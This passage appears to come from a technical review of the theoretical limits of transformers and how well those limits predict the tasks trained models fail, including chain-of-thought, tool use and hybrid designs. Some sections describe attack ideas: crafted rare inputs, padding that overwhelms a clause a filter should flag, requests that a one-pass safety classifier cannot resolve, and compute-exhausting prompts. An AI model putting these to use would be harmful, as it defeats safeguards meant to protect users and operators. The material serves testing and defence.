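The researchers' copying test does not check this number. They trained existing models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tried longer ones. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on short strings, then collapsed at a length that varied by model. The theory predicts a sharp drop, but so does the much simpler explanation that the models had learned a copying method that works only near their training lengths. Meyer and colleagues leave a numerical test of this limit to future work, so the close match they report applies only to cramming.

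### Proving how often a small model is right

One can also try to prove that failures are rare, instead of looking for one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for transformers that read a few whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head, vectors of 32 numbers and no feed-forward network. The 151 models trained on lists of four numbers had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

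The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million lists. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and that number grows more than 64-fold with each number added to the list. Gross and colleagues looked for compact proofs, which take far fewer operations, but the accuracy they guarantee is somewhat lower.

To find them, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, each number receives about 3.4 times the weight of the number that is one lower, so the model usually outputs the largest.

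This explanation makes a shorter proof possible. The model's output depends on a weighted average over the list, so it is enough to check simpler lists that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value. For the list 5, 9, 20, 12, these include 5, 5, 20, 12 and 9, 9, 20, 12. If the model outputs 20 for every such list, it also outputs 20 for the original list. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every possible list, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

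The method also handles longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes, whereas checking everything would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

The proof can also guide a search for errors, although Gross and colleagues did not use it that way. The models are certain to answer correctly on any list that passes the check, so all their errors lie among the remaining 4.7% of lists. They answer correctly on most of those too, since their actual error rate is only 0.08%. A tester who searched only the remaining lists would still find errors about 21 times as often as one who picked lists at random.

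#### Small errors that add up

Even shorter proofs guaranteed much less. Some took about $2^{21}$ operations and guaranteed 70%, and a few guaranteed almost nothing. These proofs replaced parts of the model with simple approximations and assumed the worst case for the approximation errors. Each error was small, but when several matrices were multiplied together, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle in larger networks, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors don't build up in practice.

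Researchers have since written compact proofs for other small models, including some that do arithmetic with wrap-around. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's vectors at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. If the description is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ before layer *l*, then after it the error is at most

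$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. If every $K_l$ were 3, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 590 after ten layers. In their experiments with small language models, the researchers obtained useful bounds for individual feed-forward layers but not for a whole model.

### Inputs that training almost never includes

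Compact proofs for these small models raise the question of which inputs a successful model would get wrong. Expressivity theorems don't address this. Training only corrects mistakes on inputs that appear in the training data. Among random strings of 100 bits, fewer than one in 500 has under 35 or over 65 ones. A model could therefore learn a method that only works for strings with 35 to 65 ones and still be right on more than 99.8% of its training data. These strings form a typical set, a group of inputs that together account for nearly all of the probability. The model may fail on strings with 5 or 95 ones, even if its design allows a perfect solution.

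In the task of finding the largest number, the inputs likely to cause failure can be calculated from the model's weights. If each number gets 3.4 times the weight of the number below it, a single 63 outweighs three copies of 62 but not four. A model with that ratio would answer 62 for the list 62, 62, 62, 62, 63, as long as it copies both numbers equally strongly and nothing else in the network interferes. Models trained on longer lists may learn a larger ratio, but enough copies of the smaller number will outweigh the larger one at any finite ratio. Training does little to correct this because the worst lists are so rare. The chance that a random list of 20 numbers contains one 63 and nineteen 62s is about $10^{-35}$.

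The prediction includes which wrong answer the model will give, so it would support a targeted attack. If a model of this kind picked the highest bid in an auction, a bidder could enter 62 many times, and the model would pick 62 even though a rival had offered 63.

The same reasoning can guarantee a limit on how often the model errs. For a given largest number and a given rival, the model errs only when a sum with one term per position crosses zero. If the numbers in the list are independent, the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality from probability theory, gives an upper limit on how often that happens. This works best for long lists, where checking every case is impossible.

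But such a guarantee depends on its assumptions about the inputs, and an attacker does not draw lists at random. For example, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) uses a similar model's weights to estimate its accuracy over lists in which all the numbers are different, so the estimate leaves out every list with repeated 62s.

Random testing has the same weakness, since it will practically never produce a failure with a probability of $10^{-35}$. The talk *Low probability estimation* argues for methods that use a model's weights, because they might reveal plausible failures that testing from outside would miss. So far, researchers have tried such methods on transformers with one to four layers.

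Nobody can write down the distribution of a large language model's training text, so a tester has to guess which inputs are unusual. Reasonable guesses are extreme counts, long runs of one item and many near-copies of the right answer. The control is a list of the same length with an ordinary mix of items. If the model fails only on the unusual lists, length alone is not the cause.

### What each calculation can deliver

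| | Overwhelming strings | Accessible texts | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | the next token stays the same for every allowed free text | some texts beyond a given length are out of reach | accuracy is at least a given figure |
| Names a specific failing input | yes, if the right answers differ | no | no, but narrows the search |
| Work required | an algorithm run on the weights | a formula, plus sampling to estimate *r* | an explanation of how the model works, then about $2^{25}$ operations |
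| Largest model with a useful result | one layer, width 512 | 1.5 billion weights | one layer, width 32 |

The accessible-text formula can be applied to much larger models because it uses only a few of their properties and ignores what the layers compute. For the same reason, it gives the same result for a well-trained model and a badly trained one with the same dimensions, vocabulary and range of values. The result is also not a strict certificate, because *r* is estimated from a sample of prompts and other prompts might produce larger values.

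A tester can still check a deep model for overwhelming, but without a proof. The tester puts many different short texts after a long fixed document, keeps the final question the same and records how much the token scores change. Texts that call for different answers are the most informative. If the largest change is well below half the gap between the top two tokens' scores, the document is probably overwhelming the short text, and the tester can look for a short text that should reverse the answer. Repeating the test with a shorter document shows whether length is responsible. An attacker with access to the scores could run the same test to learn, for example, how much harmless material to put before a clause the model is supposed to flag.

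## Do the theories predict which tasks trained models fail?

Calculations from a model's own weights work only for very small networks. For larger ones, the theories give a cruder classification of tasks as easy or hard for transformers in general. Altabaa and colleagues collected these classifications from seven theories and compared them with what trained models could do. Where a theory didn't classify a task, they worked out the classification themselves, sometimes with a new proof.

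Their tasks come from seven families:

- saying whether all the bits in a string are ones (ALL), whether any bit is (ANY), MAJORITY and PARITY
- reporting the symbol at a given position (INDEX), or combining the bits at two or three given positions, for example by taking their parity (INDEX-PARITY)
- combining bits in the same ways at fixed positions that the model has to discover from examples
- adding two binary numbers
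- listing the brackets that may legally come next in a balanced string, with one or two types of bracket and limited or unlimited nesting
- finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it, one, two or three times (induction)
- saying whether a list of connections contains a particular one (edge existence), or whether a route exists between two places (reachability)

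With some variants grouped together, this makes 19 tasks.

### Three experiments

To test learning, the researchers trained each four-layer transformer on one task at one input size between 8 and 256, using between 256 and 65,536 examples. They counted a task as easy if at least one run passed at size 256. To test generalisation, they trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine treatments of position, with five runs each, and counted a task as easy if at least one of the 135 models passed at every size.

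They also tested five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their makers have all since released newer models. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. The researchers turned reasoning off because the theories describe a single forward pass. A task counted as easy if any one model passed at size 128, the largest input size tested.

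To pass, a model needed 90% accuracy after the adjustment for guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no question with 128 test inputs, that allowed at most six errors. For brackets and addition, the whole answer had to be right. An answer for 128 pairs of brackets consisted of 257 lists of legal symbols, so a model passed only if it got fewer than about one list in 2,400 wrong.

### The scores

The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. Some tasks did not suit every experiment, so the totals differ.

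| Theory | Learning (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Sensitivity scores low partly because it applies to only nine of the tasks. TC0 and MPC score low because they predict that every task is easy except the two versions of reachability.

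The last row, added for comparison and calculated from the paper's results, shows the score of a rule that predicts failure on every task. This rule is clearly worse than C-RASP for small models, but it beats all seven theories for pretrained models because those models failed 15 of the 17 tasks.

The rule still cannot help a tester decide where to look first, because it makes the same prediction for every task. C-RASP hardly helps either. The pretrained models failed 11 of the 12 tasks predicted to be hard under C-RASP and 4 of the 5 predicted to be easy. A tester who tried only the predicted hard tasks would find a failure in 92% of them, compared with 88% for a tester who picked tasks at random.

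Strict scoring explains some of the rule's lead. Without addition and the four bracket tasks, which require the whole sequence to be correct, the rule and C-RASP tie at 10 out of 12. The failure rate is also a poor guide to ordinary work, because Altabaa and colleagues chose tasks on which the theories disagree.

The pretrained models passed only ALL/ANY and edge existence, which require detecting only whether one item is present. A rule that only such tasks are easy fits all 17 results, a better fit than any of the theories. But it is easy to write a rule that fits results already seen, and testing this one would require new tasks.

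### Failures with different causes

Models failed **PARITY** in all three experiments, as four of the theories predict. Three of those, Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP, predict it because no solution of the kind they describe works on arbitrarily long strings. But the small models failed even on 8-bit strings, which are too short for that limit to matter. With the largest training set of these strings, they got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their own training examples right, although they saw each string hundreds of times and could have solved the task with a table of 256 answers. Hahn and Rofin had trained transformers that solved PARITY on 25-bit strings, so the failure at 8 bits probably comes from how these models were trained. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity, the only one of the seven theories that concerns learning, comes closest to the real cause.

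Small and pretrained models differed on **MAJORITY**. The small models learned it and generalised to inputs eight times as long as those in training. This contradicts Star-free, AC0 and BAPO, whose idealised attention cannot add up evidence from the whole input. The pretrained models had some success on short strings but failed at 128 bits, as these three theories predict. However, the theories' explanation for the failure is wrong, because the pretrained models also use soft attention, which small networks can use to solve the task.

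A more likely explanation is that the pretrained models only estimated the number of ones. About a third of random 128-bit strings have between 62 and 66 ones, and the pass mark allows errors on only about 5% of strings, so a model making rough estimates would fail. Altabaa and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest more generally that tokenisation, training data and training on many tasks at once affect what a language model can do.

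**Edge existence** shows the opposite pattern. The pretrained models passed at 128 connections, while the small models failed even though the task needs only a single lookup. The researchers then changed the training by putting the question before the list and telling the model, for each connection, whether it was the one in question. After this change, small models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. One of them generalised from 32 connections to 256. The network's design therefore allowed a solution even before the training changed.

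The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped. A decoder that reads the question first can compare each connection with the question as it reads the list. But the pretrained models read the list first and still succeeded, so that order does not make the task impossible.

### Why predictions of failure do better

Pooling the verdicts of all seven theories shows a large difference between the two kinds of prediction.

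| | Learning | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that models failed | 11 of 19 (58%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Correct "hard" verdicts | 34 of 40 (85%) | 27 of 34 (79%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Correct "easy" verdicts | 47 of 83 (57%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |

Small models failed the tasks that the theories rated "hard" much more often than the average task, so the rating helps predict their failures. For pretrained models, the rating was correct 95% of the time, only slightly above the 88% expected by chance.

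The theories are less reliable when they classify a task as easy, because that doesn't show that a trained model will succeed. An upper bound such as TC0 only leaves open whether a transformer can do the task, and even where C-RASP supplies a program, training may not find the solution. For example, the bracket-counting program handles unlimited nesting with one type of bracket, but only one of the 135 models trained on this task passed at every size, and that model had no position encoding.

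A prediction that a task is hard is also easier to confirm, because any one of several problems can make a model fail. There may be no solution, training may have missed it, the position encoding may not suit the task, or the prompt may be confusing. A prediction that the task is easy holds only if nothing goes wrong.

Testers need easy tasks as controls, but only 16% of "easy" verdicts are correct for pretrained models. It is therefore safer to try tasks out before using them as controls.

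### Correct verdicts with the wrong explanation

C-RASP has the best record of the seven theories, but several of its correct predictions do not support its account of transformers. It is weak at lookup, so it predicts failure on INDEX and all its variants. The small models learned INDEX at every size, which shows that lookup was not the obstacle. C-RASP's predictions still count as correct for INDEX-PARITY, which the models could not learn, and for the version of INDEX where the model must decide whether all the chosen bits are ones. The models solved that version only up to sizes between 16 and 64, and they would probably have gone further with more training data.

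The same thing happens with induction. C-RASP rules out even a single step, but small models learned one and carried it over to longer inputs. Their failure on two and three steps is still counted as support for C-RASP. So is the pretrained models' failure on a single step, although other researchers have found attention heads that carry out exactly this step in pretrained models of many sizes.

A better way to test an explanation is to remove the feature that is supposed to matter. Altabaa and colleagues tested lookup this way by forcing attention to weight all positions equally, as C-RASP assumes. They gave each model a list of 4 to 64 keys with values and asked for the value of one key. Models with ordinary attention were right every time. Models with equal weights did well on the shortest lists but fell to about 55% accuracy on lists of 64, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the feature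 produced the predicted failure, although the restricted models may also have been harder to train.

### Where C-RASP works well

Before this comparison, C-RASP was already known for predicting length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. In 2024, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* gave this a theoretical basis. It considers an idealised learner that sees every input up to half of some maximum length and picks a transformer that is nearly the simplest one to fit them all. If an extended version of C-RASP can express the task, that transformer will also be correct on inputs up to the full length, once the maximum is large enough. Real training does not work this way, but the paper's experiments agreed with its predictions. By March 2026, *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* had described the framework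 as "empirically predictive" and used it to predict success and failure on planning problems.

The largest test of this kind supports that view. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a given regular language. They applied it to 125 languages, trained small transformers to track the state of each on strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages inside C-RASP and fell quickly for those outside it, even with ten times as much training data. The theory also separates tasks that look almost the same. One language consists of strings made of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and another of strings made of *ab* and *aabb*, but models generalised well on only one of them.

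The conditions of this test suited C-RASP. The models had no position encoding, and every task was a regular language. Yang and colleagues also kept only models that had reached 100% accuracy on new strings of the training length, trying up to 1,000 random starting points for each language. This excludes failures like the one on PARITY at 8 bits, where training never succeeds, so the test covers only whether a solution for short strings extends to long ones. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out pretrained language models, whose abilities depend on the prompt and the training data.

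Even for small models, the evidence is mixed. C-RASP can express balanced brackets with limited nesting, but none of the models Altabaa and colleagues tested generalised to the longest strings. According to Yang and colleagues, Li and Cotterell concluded in a 2025 study that transformers generalise only on a smaller class of languages. Yang and colleagues point out that the study included only three languages in C-RASP but outside this smaller class, and that its models learned to classify strings instead of predicting the next state.

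Another problem is that C-RASP can express some tasks that models do not learn. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses PARITY on strings with at most *k* ones. For any fixed *k*, a C-RASP program can list the allowed even counts, so the task should be easy. But trained transformers fail to generalise when *k* = 50.

Their explanation depends on the length of the program. A program that checks for an even number of ones up to 50 has to list 26 separate counts, while one that checks for more than 50 ones needs only a single comparison with a six-digit binary number. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the program. This upper bound grows polynomially with *k* for "more than *k* ones", but exponentially for the restricted version of PARITY.

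This replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a scale, on which tasks whose shortest programs are longer should be harder to learn. But the result is an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so it does not prove that training needs that many. Also, if every failure on an "easy" task can be explained by too little data, no experiment can refute the theory unless the theory also gives the amount of data that would have been enough.

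### How long a weakness lasts

The cause of a failure may not matter to an attacker today, but a failure of learning may disappear with better training. On the edge existence task, training on 4,096 examples with extra labels was enough for lists of up to 32 connections. An attacker who relies on such a failure has to test it again after every new release.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) shows that the training task matters as well as the amount of data. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict a row of bits in which each bit changes according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. For 8 of the 32 possible neighbourhoods, the models never received the right answer. Models trained to predict one step ahead scored 63.1% on these hidden cases, about the same as always giving the more common answer. Models trained to predict four steps in a row, using their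 own predictions as input, scored 96.7%, because a wrong guess about a hidden case led to later errors that training could correct. The rule involved only five bits at a time, so this result does not show that transformers can learn PARITY over long strings the same way.

A repair may also work only at the input sizes in the new training data. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, small models solved bracket problems with limited nesting at every size they were trained on, up to 256 pairs. Models trained on at most 32 pairs did not stay accurate on longer strings. A developer who fixes a failure with short examples should therefore test much longer ones, since an attacker can try them.

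With a small model, a researcher can find out whether training caused a failure by checking whether the model fits its own training examples and whether more data or more detailed labels help. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed commercial model, but they can repeat the same test on successive releases. A failure that stays at the same input size across several releases is more likely to come from the model's design, although each release may have had the same gap in its training data.

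## What lets deployed systems escape these limits?

Altabaa and colleagues ran their main test with reasoning turned off. They also gave GPT-5 the same prompts with medium reasoning, which let it write intermediate text before answering. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including PARITY, MAJORITY and both versions of reachability.

GPT-5 still failed on brackets, on binary addition, and on saying whether the bits at three given positions were all ones. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format probably caused the bracket failures, because it requires a list of legal symbols after every bracket. On addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens in 3% to 25% of its replies, depending on how the prompt presented the numbers, and the researchers marked those replies wrong. Excluding them would raise accuracy by up to 58 points at some sizes but would not change any task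 from failed to solved. Addition and the three-position task are easy by the standards of both AC0 and TC0, so circuit complexity does not predict these two failures.

Besides writing out their reasoning, deployed systems can run code or use a network design that the theorems do not cover.

### Written steps as extra depth

A 40-layer model that answers immediately performs 40 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, each token goes back into the first layer, so the model can perform 40,000 layers of computation in sequence. The TC0 limit applies to models with a fixed number of sequential steps, and a chain of thought makes that number grow with each token.

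For PARITY, the written steps can be a running tally, which Hahn and Rofin's experiments suggested is easier to learn. Given the string 10110, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where a 1 means that the number of ones so far is odd. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports their finding with a proof. For a certain learning procedure, it derives a low upper bound on the final error when the model works in steps, and a much higher one when it answers at once. The higher bound does not prove that learning to answer at once must fail, since the true error may be far below it.

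A model can track five people in five rooms the same way, by writing down the arrangement after each swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) generalises this to circuits. A transformer can simulate a circuit of *T* gates in *T* written steps, provided *T* grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it writes for an input of *n* tokens. Asterisks mark entries that depend on a conjecture.

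| Written steps | What the model can solve | What it cannot solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 | five rooms*, reachability* |
| About log *n* | only problems in L | reachability* |
| About *n* | every regular language, including five rooms | some languages with nested structure* |
| About $n^2$ | reachability, among others | problems that need much more than $n^4$ time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems in P | everything outside P |

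Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help. For the hard tasks, the text has to grow much faster than logarithmically with the input.

#### How a transformer keeps its place

Merrill and Sabharwal prove what written steps make possible by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The written tokens record each step of the machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the transformer adds up the machine's movements so far to work out which cell the machine has reached. The transformer then has to find the last step at which the machine wrote to that cell.

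Attention computes averages, so cell 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/50 at position 50. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation to remove the difference. Applied to (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) or to (3/50, 1/50, −3/50, −1/50), it gives the same vector:

$$\frac{(3,\,1,\,-3,\,-1)}{\sqrt{20}}$$

The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 otherwise.

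The result is 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, but for cells 100 and 101 it is only about five billionths below 1. The proof assumes attention that reads only the highest-scoring positions, so any difference is enough. Soft attention with 16-bit numbers could not detect a difference of five billionths, so a trained model needs another way to keep its place, such as numbering its steps.

### How many steps a task needs

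Written steps take time and cost money, so developers try to use fewer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that for PARITY, the number of steps a hard-attention transformer needs grows in proportion to the length of the string, so it cannot do fundamentally better than the running tally.

The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing a few input bits so that the model attends to them. Each internal vector then depends on at most *c* of the remaining free bits. With *H* heads and *L* layers, fixing another *cHL* bits is enough to determine one written token, and fixing *cHLg* bits determines a chain of *g* tokens together with the answer. If *g* grows more slowly than the string's length, some bits remain free once the string is long enough, and the model must make errors for the same reason as in Hahn's proof. Here too, *c* can be enormous, so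 the theorem does not establish how many steps a 1,000-bit string requires.

By the same argument, the regular languages fall into two groups. With hard attention, those in AC0 need no written steps, while the rest need a number of steps proportional to the input length. Finding the last status assigned to an order is in the first group, and tracking five rooms is in the second.

The researchers trained transformers on PARITY strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the full tally or only every second or third entry, but not with much shorter chains. In multiplication, the middle digits of the product depend on the most input digits. When a small transformer multiplied 12-digit numbers without written steps, it got the middle digits wrong much more often than those at either end, so a tester can predict where in the answer the errors will be. With written steps, small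 models learned to multiply at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits.

These lower bounds do not carry over directly to soft attention. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer construction computes PARITY without any chain-of-thought steps, although nobody has shown that training can find it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* leaves open whether another kind of attention allows much shorter chains that a model can learn.

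#### Experiments with limited reasoning

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, proved similar bounds in the BAPO model, where only a short summary and a few selected tokens can pass from earlier text to later text. Three tasks need a number of steps at least proportional to the input size:

- MAJORITY
- reachability
- triplet matching, which asks whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of some fixed number

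A chain of lookups is cheaper. Finding the profession of John's mother takes two steps whether the prompt lists ten people or ten thousand.

For MAJORITY, the BAPO bound is too pessimistic, since the small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues learned the task without any written steps.

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 examples per size for each task. With reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input.

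That growth alone does not prove the tokens were necessary, so the researchers also turned off the hidden reasoning and asked for visible reasoning of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy even with 101 items. The model's own reasoning was often longer than necessary, but very short reasoning reduced accuracy.

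GPT-5.2 did badly on MAJORITY in this second experiment for a different reason. When the researchers told it to count the ones step by step, it often refused or gave a wrong total without going through the steps, so a model may not use a method that works even when told to.

### Limits that remain with written steps

Qiao and colleagues proved that written steps cannot give one fixed transformer unlimited power if the model must choose every token with some minimum lead over the alternatives. In the earlier example of two very long sums that differ in one digit in the middle, that digit changes the scores for the first written token by less than the required lead, so the model writes the same first token for both. The texts still differ in only one digit, so the same happens at every later token, and the model gives both sums the same total.

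A model that keeps a running total still has this problem, because it has to find the next number among all the others. If attention scores have a fixed limit, that number's share of attention shrinks as the sum gets longer. Written steps therefore replace one hard calculation with many lookups that are also subject to dilution. But as with a single pass, the formula does not guarantee failure at any realistic length for a model with dozens of layers.

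Two further results drop the requirement of a minimum lead:

- A transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic at every length, because rounding eventually makes different sums look the same to it.
- Even with exact arithmetic, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that solves sums of every length by one fixed step-by-step method. This assumes that training ends at weights spread over a continuous range.

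*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports a seemingly opposite result, that transformers with unlimited written steps can carry out any computation. The two results are compatible because this one assumes hard attention, which can pick out a single position in a text of any length, while Qiao and colleagues assume that a given transformer's attention scores never exceed a fixed limit.

### Handing the work to a tool

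Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent can carry out any computation even if its transformers have fixed precision. The agent stores its work in an external memory. In each round, one transformer selects the next step, another does a small piece of the calculation, and simple tools move text in and out of memory. One transformer therefore no longer has to do the whole calculation in a single growing text.

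They compared agents of this kind with single models that could write out their reasoning, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The agent's tools only fetched two numbers and wrote back the result, so a language model still did all the arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher by 18 points for Qwen3-8B, 23 for Llama3.1-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

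With GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126 over the whole set, but replies that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better than the single model, since each extra call is another chance to fail. Expressions of thirty operations are far too short for the theorems to apply, so the experiment shows that dividing up the work helps in practice but does not test the theoretical limit.

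A tool that runs code goes further, because a single line of Python can count the button presses in the door's log, and no theorem about transformers applies to the result. But the model must still decide to use the tool, write the right program and give it the right data. If the log is in a file, the program can read it directly. If the user pasted it into the chat, the model may have to type it out again, and Wen and colleagues found that leading models copy repetitive text badly.

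Testers can separate these problems by supplying the same list once as a file and once as pasted text. If only the pasted version fails, the model probably made a copying error. An attacker who knows that the software retypes its input could choose a list that is hard to copy, which could produce a wrong count even if the counting program is correct.

### Changing the network

Some designs weaken the limits without having the model write out intermediate steps. Hahn's dilution lemma and the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues both assume that attention scores stay within fixed bounds. Multiplying the scores by log *n* breaks that assumption and helps a model find one item in a long text. But it adds no sequential steps, so the model still can't track five rooms if TC0 and NC1 differ.

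Extra depth adds sequential steps. A transformer can track the five rooms by combining neighbouring swaps, and the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, as one way to improve on long written reasoning. A looped transformer still has a fixed depth if its designer sets the number of loops in advance.

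Padding the input with blank tokens gives the model more positions to compute with in parallel. With enough padding, transformers whose attention averages over the highest-scoring positions can solve every problem in TC0. They can solve none outside it, because padding adds no sequential steps.

Padding does little to help transformers compute PARITY in practice. With hard attention that reads one position, a transformer would need a number of padding tokens that grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length. In the training experiments of *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, padding with dots helped much less than a written tally, even when there were many more dots than bits.

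#### Adding a memory that runs along the text

Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. The TC0 limit assumes a network without such a memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, build on earlier proofs that the right kind of recurrent layer can track room swaps of any length. In their recurrent layers, each token changes the memory *S* by the rule

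$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ selects what to change, $v_t$ is new content, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory survives. The matrix *I* leaves everything as it is.

Suppose two columns of *S* record who is in rooms 1 and 2. If α and β are close to 1, *v* is zero and *k* is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the memory is multiplied by almost exactly the matrix on the left:

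$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad I - kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two columns. Without the factor of 2, the layer applies the matrix on the right, which replaces both columns with their average and erases the information about who is where.

Several hybrids released before Olmo Hybrid, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, lack this factor. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model with recurrent layers tracks swaps well.

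Recurrent layers have a different weakness, which is that their fixed-size memory cannot support looking up arbitrary items in a long list. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 0.55 million numbers however long the text is, while a comparable attention layer stores 67 million at 32,000 tokens and more with every further token. Merrill and colleagues combined tracking and lookup in one task, where a model must follow swaps among five variables that point to places in a list, then report the item that one of them points to. In small trained models, pure attention and pure recurrence both lost accuracy on long inputs, while the hybrid stayed accurate.

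They also trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights. On a standard test of long-context abilities at 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9, while a similar transformer that used the same method of extending its context scored 70.9. With a different extension method, the hybrid scored 85.0. These scores are useful evidence about long inputs, but the benchmark does not isolate the ability to track swaps.

### Components that still answer in one pass

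The theorems about a single pass still apply to the smaller models inside many AI products, which usually run once and output a label or a score. For example, an input classifier flags forbidden requests, a reranker sorts search results by relevance, and a reward model grades another model's answers during training. The theorems also apply to chatbots whose reasoning is turned off because they must reply at once.

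The closest evidence on components such as filters comes from chat models with reasoning off. These models failed 15 of 17 tasks in Altabaa and colleagues' main test, and their accuracy fell to the level of guessing in Tomlinson and colleagues' experiments. A model trained for one job may do better, as the small transformers did on MAJORITY, or worse, because designers often keep these components small to make them fast. Testers therefore have to check each component separately, and a good result for the whole product with reasoning on does not show that its filter is reliable.

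If a classifier checks each request in one pass while the main model can reason at length, an attacker could exploit the difference with a request whose meaning becomes clear only after a long series of swaps. The main model could work through the swaps in writing, but the classifier would have to resolve them all at once. In theory, this gap should widen with the number of swaps. However, the classifier could block such a request because it looks strange, without working out what it means.

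A one-pass component can be more reliable if it checks written steps instead of computing the answer. In a running tally for PARITY, each entry must follow from the previous entry and one input bit. Attention can check all the entries in parallel, and the model then only has to detect whether any check failed. This is one of the few kinds of task that pretrained models did well. A reward model that receives the full tally therefore has an easier task than one that receives only the final answer, though it can still miss errors if it has trouble matching each entry to the right bit.

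### Inputs that make reasoning expensive

Reasoning also gives an attacker a new target, the amount of computation needed to produce an answer. In the experiments of Tomlinson and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 reasoning tokens on MAJORITY and triplet matching with 101 items, or roughly 80 to 90 tokens per item. Its accuracy on MAJORITY still fell to about 75% at the larger sizes. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so computation grows faster than the number of tokens. If the number of reasoning steps grows in proportion to the input, doubling the input roughly quadruples the attention computation.

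A short prompt can also require a lot of computation. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling puzzles, cannot be solved in a polynomial number of written steps unless P equals NP. An attacker could hide such a puzzle in an ordinary-looking request, although a model might give up early or guess.

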